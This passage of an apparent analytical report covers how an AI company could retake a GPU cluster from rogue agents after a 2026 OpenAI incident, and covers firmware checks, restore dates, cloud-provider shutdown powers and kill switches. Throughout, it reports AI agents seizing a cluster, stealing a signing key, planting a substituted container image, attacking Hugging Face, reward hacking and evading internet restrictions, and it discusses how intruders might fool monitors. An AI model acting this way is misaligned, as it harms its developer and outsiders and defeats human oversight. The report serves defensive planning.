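The controllers should come first, because staff often use them to reinstall the servers. On network devices, CISA has agencies check both the settings in use and any that would load at the next restart. It also has them compare the running software with hashes from the manufacturer. But a compromised device could report the right hash for software it isn't running, so CISA recommends reloading a good copy and restarting the device where possible.

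Even reloading can fail if the old firmware handles its own replacement and falsely reports that it installed the new version. To address this, NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018) calls for devices that accept only authenticated firmware updates, detect unauthorised changes to their firmware and important settings, and can restore a good version. The parts that do this, called roots of trust, must be protected against the firmware they check. A company can't easily add them to servers it already owns, so it has to ask for them when it buys the servers.

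Attestation lets staff check, from a machine outside the cluster, which programs a server has started. As the server boots, each program records the hash of the next one in a security chip before starting it. The chip links these hashes in a chain, like the one that protects logs, so a later program can't erase an earlier entry. Staff send the server a random number, and the chip signs it together with the record, which stops the server from replaying an old answer. Staff then compare the signed record with the one they expect.

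A server can pass attestation and still be insecure. The approved software may itself be vulnerable, as Artifactory was, or an intruder may take over a program after it has started, without changing the record. Attestation doesn't cover devices that nobody measures, and it can't detect the intruder's version of a program if that version is already on the approved list. It also depends on the security chip and the first program to run being sound.

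Staff could remove the boards from a small share of the servers and read their chips directly. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with eight per server has 12,500 servers. If an intruder altered the firmware on 1% of them, inspecting a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming that inspection always detects the change. If the intruder altered only one server, the chance of finding it would be 2.4%. Inspection by hand can therefore help check whether a widespread clean-up worked, but it is unlikely to find a single altered server.

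### When the suspect wrote the software

An ordinary company can often rebuild from software that the intruder had no part in. But at an AI company, the suspected model may have written much of the code, generated some of the training data and run the experiments behind the latest results.

Software can also be replaced without its name changing, so staff should compare each file's hash with a list kept where the intruder couldn't reach it. OpenAI found that its agents had replaced a stored copy of a trusted container image in Artifactory with their own version, under the same name. It found no evidence that any job had run the substitute, but a company that rebuilt from that store could have installed the agents' software.

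Reading the source code may not be enough to find an intruder's changes. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He described a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, with two changes that did not appear in its own source code. It added a secret way in whenever it compiled the login program, and it added both changes to any new version of itself that it compiled.

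Thompson could then delete the changes from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but a new compiler built from it with the old compiler would still contain the hidden changes.

David Wheeler, a computer scientist, later developed a check for this. Staff compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler came from that source, and compiling always gives the same output, the final result should match the suspect compiler exactly. The check needs a second compiler that doesn't contain the same trick. For an AI company, that means keeping build tools that predate the suspect model, on machines the model has never used.

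Staff also have to read the code, and there may be too much of it. If the model wrote a million lines in the period under suspicion and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, 25 reviewers would need 25 eight-hour days. If only 50,000 of those lines affect identity, monitoring, the control plane or the release pipeline, the same reviewers could read them in little more than a day. The rest could run in a segment with few permissions until someone reviews it, or the company could have an unrelated model rewrite it.

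Checkpoints are harder to check than code, because nobody can read a model's weights the way they read source code. Good training results don't prove that a checkpoint can be trusted. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded it for this. OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning from past runs and found that this kind of cheating had increased during the training that led to the July incident.

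A company could test a suspect checkpoint in isolation, but a clean result would show only how the model behaved in those tests. Retraining from an earlier checkpoint is safer if the training data and tasks are sound. If flawed tasks remain, the new model may learn the same habits as the old one.

### Choosing a restore date

The obvious backup to restore is the last one made before the intrusion, but an intrusion can have several plausible starting dates. The table applies the dates from OpenAI's timeline to an imaginary cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with lost work up to 20 July counted at $6 million a day.

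| Restore to just before | What happened on that date | Work lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Agents took control of the cluster | 1 day | $6 million |
| 26 June | Agents first became Artifactory administrators | 24 days | $144 million |
| 26 May | Agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet | 55 days | $330 million |
| 20 April | Agents first wrote a file to Artifactory | 91 days | $546 million |

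The first choice would lose little work, but it would restore a system from which agents had already stolen the signing key. The last would remove everything these agents are known to have left in Artifactory, but also three months of legitimate work. Even the April backup would contain the flaws the agents used, so staff would have to fix them before reconnecting anything.

A company can compare dates by adding the cost of lost work to the expected cost of not going back far enough. Suppose a failed eviction would cost $500 million, and the chance that the intrusion began more than *t* days ago halves for every ten days. In millions of dollars:

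expected cost = 6*t* + 500 × 0.5^(*t*/10)

The best choice is to go back about 25 days, which costs $238 million on average, compared with $310 million for ten days and $271 million for 40 days.

But staff can use different dates for different parts of the cluster and keep some of the later work. They can install current, patched software from outside sources, restore accounts and permissions from an old backup, and quarantine recent research until someone has checked it. If checking a day of work costs $1 million, compared with $6 million for losing it, the best date in the example moves back to about 51 days, and the expected cost falls to $66 million.

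### Which tools can investigators trust?

A compromised server can give a false list of its running programs, so it is safer to copy its disk and examine the copy on a clean machine. NIST recommends monitoring security tools for signs of tampering, since an investigator might otherwise rely on one that the intruder has altered.

Even with trustworthy tools, there may be too much for people to read. Hugging Face had this problem after OpenAI's agents broke in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. At one minute per event, a person would need about 280 hours to read that many. Hugging Face's agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity, which the company says took hours instead of the usual days.

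Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands, and the filters didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

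Hugging Face published more technical detail on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its reconstruction by then covered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to a company summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Hugging Face had recovered logs from an outside machine that the agents used as a base, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the encrypted material.

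Those logs came from a machine under the agents' control, so on their own they would be weak evidence. Hugging Face matched them with records from its own platform, which makes the reconstruction much more convincing. But the 17,600 actions are only those the company could recover.

An AI company can use its own model with the filters switched off, but that model may be the intruder or closely related to it. The outside investigation of the July incident relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attacking agents. OpenAI has used its own models to look for vulnerabilities in its research environment. This can be very useful because staff can check a reported vulnerability themselves. Accepting a related model's conclusion that a machine is clean is riskier, because there may be nothing for staff to check.

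Using two unrelated models gives staff a rough way to estimate what both have missed. If one finds 40 footholds, the other finds 36, and 30 are on both lists, then:

estimated total = 40 × 36 / 30 = 48

Together the two models found 46 footholds, so about two are probably missing. This estimate is reliable only if the models' errors are independent and every foothold is about equally easy to find. Two related models might find the same 35 because they overlook the same things. The estimate would then round to 41, the number on their combined list, and staff might wrongly conclude that the list was complete.

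Any model used for this work should have read-only copies of the evidence, no internet access and no ability to change the cluster. The logs may contain text that the intruder wrote to influence whoever reads them, so a person should check the evidence behind important findings.

### When can staff declare the cluster retaken?

Staff can reconnect the log machines and identity service first, then the control plane, then a few nodes running ordinary jobs without agents. An unauthorised job using ten GPUs is easier to spot when little else is running. Staff could then restore agents based on an unrelated model, and bring back the suspect model last, if at all. OpenAI decides separately for each type of work whether its models can run again, and didn't automatically allow even lower-risk cyber evaluations to resume.

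At each stage, staff need evidence that they have removed the intruder's routes, not just that nothing has gone wrong. It would be reasonable to require all of the following before calling a cluster retaken:

- Staff can explain how the intruder got in and moved around, and those routes fail when a separate team tests them.
- Old credentials no longer work, including any that someone could make with a stolen signing key.
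- Every connected machine has software from a known-good source and passes attestation where the hardware supports it. Staff have disconnected the exceptions.
- Power and network records match the list of approved jobs.
- Staff have found every running copy of the suspect model and restricted access to its checkpoints.
- Monitors detect harmless test intrusions that staff carry out without warning the people on call.

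If staff can't explain how the intruder got in, they could still reopen the cluster after a wider rebuild, but they should treat reopening as a calculated risk. CISA has agencies report unfinished work and remaining risk to senior leaders before they reconnect to the internet.

It is easy to read too much into a search that finds no tampering. Hugging Face reported that it had "verified clean" its software supply chain (its container images and published packages). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove that the intruder had no write access. OpenAI's report supports this point: its agents modified a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed a change, but nobody merged or released it.

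The absence of alerts is even weaker evidence. From 8 to 19 July, OpenAI's agents had internet access, apparently without anyone at the company noticing. The more likely the monitors were to catch an intruder who was still there, the more reassuring a month without alerts should be. The table assumes that staff initially put the chance that the eviction failed at 20%, and that there are no false alarms.

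| Chance of an alert within a month if the intruder remains | Chance that it remains after a month without alerts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |

Test intrusions help staff estimate the figure in the first column, but only for an intruder that behaves like the tests. An intruder that does nothing for a month won't trigger an alert, however good the monitors are. CISA warned agencies to keep watching for weeks after reconnecting because the SolarWinds hackers had shown "extreme patience". OpenAI now plans to use decoys and automated tests of its monitoring, and to clarify who may approve restoration. Whoever does so will have to decide while there is still some chance that the intruder is there.

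## What could cloud providers and data-centre operators do independently?

An intruder that has locked an AI company's staff out of their systems may have no control over the company that supplies the building or the machines. That supplier has its own employees, accounts and switches. It can measure some of what the cluster is doing and can usually turn the cluster off. What else it can do depends mainly on what the AI company rents from it.

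### Three arrangements

An AI company can own and run the whole site. SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI earlier in 2026, does this, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic* reports. SpaceX now trains its models at the Colossus 2 site, according to CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal*.

A company can instead rent space and power in someone else's building and install its own machines there. Anthropic's $50 billion investment with Fluidstack, a data-centre developer, may be an example, but The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* lists the deal without specifying who will own the machines or run the building.

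The third option is to rent the machines too. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use the full capacity of SpaceX's older site, Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. OpenAI rents from the cloud company CoreWeave under a *Master Services Agreement* for a "bare metal environment", which normally means physical machines with none of the provider's software underneath the customer's operating system. Meta is also a CoreWeave customer, under a separate *Master Services Agreement*.

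The table shows who usually controls what, though individual contracts vary.

| | Company owns the site | Company rents space and power | Company rents machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | AI company | AI company | Provider |
| Network | AI company | AI company between its own machines; often the operator at the edge of the building | Provider |
| Power | AI company | Operator | Provider, or the provider's landlord |
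| Doors | AI company | Operator; the AI company may lock its own area | Provider, or the provider's landlord |
| Accounts | AI company | AI company | AI company inside its account; the provider controls the account itself |

If the AI company owns the site, its electricity and network suppliers are the only outsiders who could cut it off, and the site's generators would keep it running if the electricity supplier did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates access control by cloud providers as "currently deployable" but notes that it doesn't cover machines on a company's own premises.

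### What an operator can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts what providers can know about a customer into five kinds of data. The last column applies this list to a rogue deployment.

| Data | Do providers have it? | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as login times and addresses | Yes | Someone unexpected using the company's top-level account |
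| Billing records | Yes | Rented machines that nobody at the company ordered |
| Power use and network traffic across the cluster | Yes | Work on machines that should be idle |
| Chip and memory use on each machine | Some do | The same, in more detail |
| Code and data | Normally no | Which model is running, and what it is doing |

Operators also replace broken parts, so they might notice that a supposedly idle GPU keeps overheating. A landlord that supplies only space and power sees much less than a cloud provider. The landlord has power readings, door records and perhaps the volume of traffic leaving the building.

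These records become more useful if the operator knows what should be running. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers to declare their workloads and check the declarations against measurements. Suppose an AI company declares that 18,000 of its 20,000 GPUs will be busy overnight. With the site meter from the earlier example, the operator could detect 400 extra busy GPUs, which would add 240 kilowatts, but could not detect ten extra GPUs.

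An operator can sometimes raise the alarm first, as Alibaba Cloud's firewall did when the ROME agent was mining cryptocurrency, but this isn't reliable. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists about detecting AI systems outside human control. One of them, an AI security engineer, described years of attempts to flag abnormal server or browser behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written signatures of known threats had worked better, but there are few known rogue deployments to base signatures on. An operator is therefore more useful for checking a suspicion that the company already has.

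### How confidential computing weakens the witness

Encryption limits what an operator can learn. For example, the operator can see that 900 gigabytes left a storage server but not whether they were model weights or training data.

The provider can copy the memory of an ordinary rented virtual machine because its own software runs underneath the customer's operating system. Such a copy would be valuable to investigators because an intruder who controlled only the customer's operating system couldn't tamper with the copying.

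Confidential computing blocks this route. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the provider can't read, so a copy is useless to the provider and probably to the customer too. Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that many modern processors and AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, had this feature and that providers were increasingly offering it.

An AI company has good reason to want this protection, since a dishonest employee of the provider could otherwise steal the company's model weights. But the processor can't distinguish an authorised program from a rogue one, so the protection also hides a rogue deployment from the provider. The provider could still measure the machine's power use and network traffic, and switch it off.

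Heim and colleagues suggest using the same technology to let customers prove facts about their workloads without revealing anything else. An AI company could have each rented machine prove to the provider that it had started the approved inference service with its monitor attached. The provider would learn the software's fingerprint without seeing any weights or user requests, and could report every machine that failed to prove this. This would give the provider better evidence about a rogue deployment than it has now.

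As of 2024, companies had not fully validated these techniques in production, and the usual limits of attestation would still apply. The provider would also have to keep the list of approved software where the AI company's administrators couldn't change it alone, or an intruder with their accounts could add its own version.

### What an operator can do

| Action | Who could do it | Main drawback |
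|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account | Cloud provider | Locks out responders along with the intruder |
| Isolate part of the network | Cloud provider; a landlord only if it runs the connections | Work inside the isolated part continues |
| Switch machines off | Cloud provider, through its own controllers; landlord, at the breakers | Destroys whatever is in memory |
| Deny entry | Whoever runs the doors | Could keep out the people sent to help |
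| Preserve records | Either, for the records it has | Contents may be encrypted |

Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for providers to cut off an account, and say that providers already do this widely. They write that a provider can't currently stop one particular model unless it can see the customer's code or data. So a provider can't remove a rogue deployment and leave everything else running unless the customer tells it which machines to stop.

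A company can make this easier by giving each segment its own account, so that the provider can suspend one without stopping the others.

The provider can also restore the company's access if an intruder takes over the top-level account and removes everyone else from it, which the staff can't undo by themselves. The provider can freeze the account, check who really represents the company and issue new credentials. It should freeze the account first, because otherwise the intruder could keep renting machines or deleting backups during the check.

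Providers delete many of their records on a schedule, so a company that suspects an intrusion should immediately ask its provider to keep the login, traffic and power records. The provider should store them where the company's own accounts can't delete them.

### What the contracts permit

The table compares the standard customer agreement that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updated on 1 June 2026 with the terms that Google Cloud used before revising them in September 2026.

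| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate suspension | Allowed on notice if AWS reasonably determines that the use poses a security risk to its services or any third party, or could harm other customers | Allowed if Google reasonably believes it is needed to protect its services, infrastructure or other customers, or if it suspects unauthorised third-party access |
| Looking at customer data | Only as needed to run the service or comply with the law | Also allowed when investigating a possible breach of its use policy |
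| Liability | Excludes lost profits and unavailability; otherwise generally capped at 12 months of fees | Excludes lost profits and revenue; otherwise generally capped at 12 months of fees |

Google's terms also let it suspend a customer immediately for certain breaches, including violating its use policy and mining cryptocurrency without its approval. An agent like ROME could therefore have got its developer suspended at once. A separate clause gives customers 24 hours to correct a breach of the use policy. That looks far too slow for an AI that takes hundreds of actions an hour, but Google could use the immediate-suspension clause instead.

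An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit the AWS wording well, because that attack endangered a third party. A quiet rogue deployment that used only its developer's own GPUs fits less clearly under either agreement. Google's clause on third-party access seems to describe a hacker, and it is unclear whether it also covers a customer's own model. Under both agreements, the customer is responsible for what happens in its account, and the provider "may" suspend the account but has no duty to.

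The process also suits this emergency poorly. When Google suspends a project, it shuts down the running workloads and users lose access, according to Google Cloud's *project suspension guidelines*. Staff would then be unable to examine the machines while they were running. Google notifies the owners by email, and an intruder who controls the company's mail might read the notice first.

A mistaken suspension could also last a while. According to a Google support page, emergency suspensions can come without notice, and staff answer most appeals within two business days. A two-day suspension would cost the owner of a 100,000-GPU cluster about $12 million, though a customer of that size could probably get an answer sooner by phoning its account manager.

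The larger gap is that neither agreement's rules on suspension and termination include a procedure for a customer to order an emergency shutdown. Closing the account is a bad substitute because it ends the contract, and AWS normally promises to leave the customer's data in place for only 30 days afterwards.

These standard terms may not govern the largest AI companies. According to Google's page, customers who have signed separate terms are bound by those instead, and CoreWeave negotiated its own agreements with OpenAI and Meta. An AI company could therefore negotiate to add what is missing. The contract could name the people who may order a shutdown, list the actions they can request, set a deadline for each action, and specify which records the provider must keep. It also has to specify how the provider will verify that an order is real.

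### A shutdown order and a message cancelling it

Suppose the night manager of a data centre gets a call at 02:10. The caller claims to be the AI company's head of security and orders the manager to cut power to a hall of 20,000 GPUs. The manager cuts it. At 02:25 the manager gets an email from the head of security's account, saying that the order was a mistake and asking for power to be restored.

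The order might be genuine and the cancellation forged by an intruder that wants to keep running. The head of security might really have changed their mind. Or a saboteur might have forged the order, and the company is now trying to undo the damage. The manager can't tell from the two messages which of these happened.

The manager can still make a reasonable decision, because one mistake could do far more harm than the other. Keeping the hall off for another hour costs $50,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. If the cancellation has a 1% chance of being forged, waiting is worthwhile whenever wrongly restoring power would cause more than $5 million of harm. The operator should therefore require stronger proof to restart machines than to stop them, as with the rule of two to start and one to stop.

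The simplest proof is a call-back. The manager hangs up and dials a number from a printed list that the two companies agreed on in advance, never a number from the message. The phones on the list must work without the AI company's login or office phone system. Recognising the person's voice isn't enough, because software can imitate voices. If each person has a 60% chance of answering at night, independently of the others, a list of five gives a 99% chance of reaching at least one.

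An intruder might get its own number onto the list weeks beforehand, so the operator should accept changes to the list only in person and confirm them by phoning the people already on it.

Code words protect against someone who diverts a call or steals a phone. Each company keeps the same numbered list of random words on paper, and the manager asks for one chosen at random. Both companies cross out each word after use so that an eavesdropper can't reuse it. Orders to stop and orders to restart should have separate lists, held by different people. The AI company also needs a list for checking the operator, because an intruder could pose as the operator and falsely confirm that the machines are off.

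The operator can require two named people to come to the site with identification before a restart. If they take three hours to arrive, the hall loses $150,000 of machine time, which is acceptable after a serious alarm. Requiring the same for a shutdown would give an intruder three more hours.

The companies also have to agree on what happens if nobody answers. A sensible default is to disconnect the hall from the network while the manager works through the list, because disconnecting it is easy to reverse.

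All of this needs rehearsal, preferably at night and without warning the people on shift. The company could include the operator in its power-cut drills and send it a forged cancellation. The drills would also reveal wrong phone numbers and new employees who have never seen the code list. Even a perfect procedure only establishes who gave the order, and that person could still be mistaken or dishonest.

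### The case for using providers as a check

Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to banks, which governments require to identify customers, keep records and block illegal payments. Developing and running the most capable models takes so many chips that most of the work happens in a few large data centres. Governments can detect and count chips, and a provider can deny access to them. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers report, and enforce rules by restricting compute. Enforcement could include disabling an AI system that behaves uncontrollably, such as one that spreads like a computer worm.

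The paper is about helping governments regulate AI developers, but much of its argument also applies to retaking a cluster. A provider already has the meters and switches. Its staff don't depend on the developer's identity service, and they have less reason than the developer's researchers to believe that an expensive run should continue. OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents scanning the network on 27 June and let them carry on. An outsider with a duty to ask questions might have made them explain that decision.

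Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover companies that supply their own compute, so that a developer can't escape them by calling its use internal. That would be hard to apply when one company is both developer and provider. A separate department can keep its own records, but the same executives can overrule it, and one compromised login may give access to both the developer's and the provider's systems.

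Later work extends the case to inference, which matters more than training for a rogue deployment. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that the same reasoning applies, but that providers would have to deal with huge numbers of small, automated requests instead of a few long jobs from known customers. Bollinger and colleagues are more optimistic. They regard traffic to the few providers that run most of the strongest models as the most reliable sign of an AI operating outside human control, because those models are so concentrated.

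That sign is much weaker for a rogue internal deployment. A complete rogue instance would send no queries to the developer's own inference service. An unauthorised client would send queries to that service, perhaps in the same building, but the developer's agents also send it enormous numbers of legitimate queries.

### Why a provider might not act

A provider may depend too heavily on a customer to interrupt its service. A night manager will hesitate to cut off a very large customer on a suspicion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic was SpaceX's largest customer by October 2026. It calculates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything it has agreed to. CoreWeave (2025) announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion, under which OpenAI would also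 receive $350 million of CoreWeave's shares.

SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, so Anthropic could suspect that a shutdown was meant to hurt its business, and might reasonably refuse to let SpaceX alone decide when the cluster is dangerous. This conflict of interest matters less if the provider acts mainly on the customer's authenticated orders and uses its own discretion only in narrow cases, such as an attack on a third party.

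Providers' limited knowledge is a more basic problem. AI companies pay for heavy GPU use, so it wouldn't by itself reveal a rogue deployment. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high in real use. Even if a provider could have seen OpenAI's agents attacking software in July, it would also have needed to know which attacks were part of the test.

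Fear of being sued could make a provider even slower to act. The standard terms exclude a customer's lost profits, which would probably be the largest loss from a wrongful shutdown, but the provider can suspend service only under the conditions in the contract. The terms also cap liability at 12 months' fees, which would still be $15 billion for a customer paying $1.25 billion a month. The contract could protect a provider that follows an authenticated order or acts in good faith within agreed limits, but it should still leave the provider liable for carelessness, such as ignoring the call-back list.

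Finally, the provider may rely on the same AI as its customer. Cloud companies also use coding agents. Bollinger and colleagues, citing the Guardian, describe an AWS agent that was asked to fix a routine bug in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. This was an accident at one company, but it shows how much access such agents can have to a provider's systems.

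If the provider's AI agents run on the developer's model, they might share whatever fault caused the rogue deployment. Turning off the developer's inference service would also stop those agents, perhaps in the middle of the incident response. The provider's staff should be able to isolate a network, switch off machines and open the doors without any AI model, using tools and printed instructions they have practised with.

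## Who decides to shut a cluster down, and what do rules require?

A data-centre manager who can cut the power still needs an order from someone authorised to give it. That person will probably have to decide before anyone knows whether the alarm is real. They have to weigh the days of work that a mistaken shutdown would lose against the risk that the company loses control of its cluster by missing an intrusion.

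### Comparing the two mistakes

Suppose staff suspect that a rogue deployment is running in a 2,000-GPU segment of a 100,000-GPU cluster. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the harm, which matches a threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework counts losses above $1 billion from a single incident as severe.

- If the compromise is real and staff keep everything running while they investigate, the expected harm is $1 billion.
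- Stopping the segment for three days costs $0.36 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour. It prevents 60% of the harm, because the intruder may already have spread.
- Stopping the whole cluster for three days costs $18 million and prevents 95% of the harm.

If *p* is the probability that the compromise is real, the expected costs in millions of dollars are 1,000*p* for keeping everything running, 0.36 + 400*p* for stopping the segment, and 18 + 50*p* for stopping the cluster.

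| Probability of a real compromise | Keep running | Stop the segment | Stop the cluster | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 million | $0.4 million | $18.0 million | Keep running |
| 1% | $10 million | $4.4 million | $18.5 million | Stop the segment |
| 5% | $50 million | $20.4 million | $20.5 million | Stop the segment, barely |
| 20% | $200 million | $80.4 million | $28 million | Stop the cluster |
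| 50% | $500 million | $200.4 million | $43 million | Stop the cluster |

Stopping the segment becomes worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real reaches about 0.06%, and stopping the whole cluster at about 5%. So in this example staff should sometimes stop all 100,000 GPUs even when they think the alarm is probably false.

The probability that an alarm signals a real compromise depends on how common compromises are and how good the alarm is. If the chance of a compromise was 1 in 1,000 before the alarm, and the alarm is 50 times as likely to sound when there is a compromise as when there is none, the chance rises to about 4.8%, which justifies stopping the segment. If staff then find an unexplained load on a power meter, and such a load is ten times as likely in a compromise, the chance rises to about 33%, and they should stop the whole cluster. This calculation assumes that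 the alarm and the meter don't share a cause of error.

Waiting for better evidence also costs money. If there is a 5% chance that the intruder is real, and a real intruder does $50 million of harm an hour, each hour of waiting costs $2.5 million on average. After a little over seven hours, that adds up to the cost of stopping the cluster.

The $1 billion is the least certain number in the example, because nobody knows what losing control of a capable model would cost. If the harm were $10 billion, stopping the cluster would make sense at a probability of only 0.5%. Two engineers could therefore agree about the evidence and still reasonably disagree about what to do. Executives should tell on-call staff beforehand how likely a compromise has to be before they must stop the segment or the cluster, so that an engineer doesn't have to estimate the harm in the middle of the night.

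### Who can give the order

At OpenAI, on-call staff can stop an individual run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If these teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This is a sensible default for a single run, because pausing one does little harm and a suspicion that three teams can't rule out will often be more than 0.06% likely to be right. It also reverses the approach of 27 June, when on-call staff let a suspicious run continue. But the 30 minutes start only when the teams get the alert, which OpenAI aims to send within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something. One agent could take about 360 actions over the full hour. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically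 if nobody answers the alert.

Executives make the larger decisions about a model's development and release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process suits decisions that can take weeks, such as whether a model is safe enough to release.

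Stopping a whole cluster falls somewhere between the two. Section IX.D of OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes planned changes to the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It explains that misbehaving agents don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so the response may need specialists from several teams. OpenAI plans a protocol that will:

- set severity levels and define which behaviour triggers escalation, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents
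- make sure that warnings from monitors and employees reach the right people
- specify which teams must take part in the response
- clarify who can pause or end activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, notify affected outsiders and approve restoration

The second item addresses the failure to pass on what one team saw in late May. The last is the most important for retaking a cluster. But Section IX.D doesn't identify which role will hold each of these powers or who could stop an entire cluster. Neither it nor the two posts that OpenAI published about its response in August describe a rehearsal of such a shutdown.

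Other companies' frameworks have also concentrated on whether a model is too dangerous for its safeguards, which is a different decision from whether to shut down a cluster immediately. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 left the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promised exercises for incidents such as a security breach involving model weights, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, internal councils reviewed the company's plans for handling dangerous capabilities.

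### When the order doesn't take effect

On 20 September 2026, about a month after OpenAI published the 30-minute rule, an internal research model got around the internet restrictions in its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI's monitors detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", as OpenAI put it. Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

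If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allows. The automatic stop may have made things worse by failing, because people who expect a dangerous run to stop by itself can assume that a run still going isn't dangerous. On-call staff need a rule for when the automatic stop fails, and the obvious one is to stop the run by hand immediately.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name, which the company introduced in November to stop research jobs. Every job gets an identification number, and the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in the engine because research code is decentralised and changes often. The model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of a stop order.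 If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request.

A researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. After a stop, the research program may keep running, but it can't get any more output from the model. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, how often it has used Control Room, or how many stops were false alarms.

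Control Room should work well against an authorised run that misbehaves, as in July and September. It should also stop an unauthorised client that uses an approved job's number, once staff know which job to stop. A complete rogue instance could avoid it by running the weights on an inference engine that doesn't check with Control Room. An intruder that took over Control Room could presumably authorise its own jobs. Engines that do check refuse all requests when Control Room is down, so responders need tools that don't depend on it.

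### What companies have stopped so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped valuable work in 2026. The table gives the main cases for which they have published details.

| When | What stopped | For how long | What happened before work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | OpenAI employees' access to a model trained for long tasks | Not stated | New tests and monitoring of whole sequences of actions; only limited access returned |
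| After the July incident | Use of OpenAI's frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Varied | OpenAI reviewed each workload separately |
| August | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI strengthened and attacked its own research environments, and extended its monitoring |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | Smaller runs to test the safeguards and the models' behaviour |
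| 20 September | Training of OpenAI's most capable models, and much of their internal use | 11 days | More attacks on its own defences, repairs, and changes to monitoring and shutdown systems |
| November | Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Planned improvements to security and alignment |

The first case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. The case is a useful precedent because OpenAI withdrew a model from its own employees, not just from customers.

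None of these pauses shut down a cluster. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the August pause. OpenAI's two August posts describe the pauses as the company's decisions but don't identify who made them. Axios quoted the chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, on the urgency of the work, but that doesn't establish that he ordered the pause.

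OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Training now runs without live internet access, and agents use an "offline world" of saved web pages instead.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, such as those for logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also escaped from virtual machines and found ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI says it used these findings to repair and strengthen its defences.

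The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. A hidden route that is harder to exploit could still exist. It would be unreasonable to demand proof that none does, but OpenAI itself decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, and it had an interest in resuming training.

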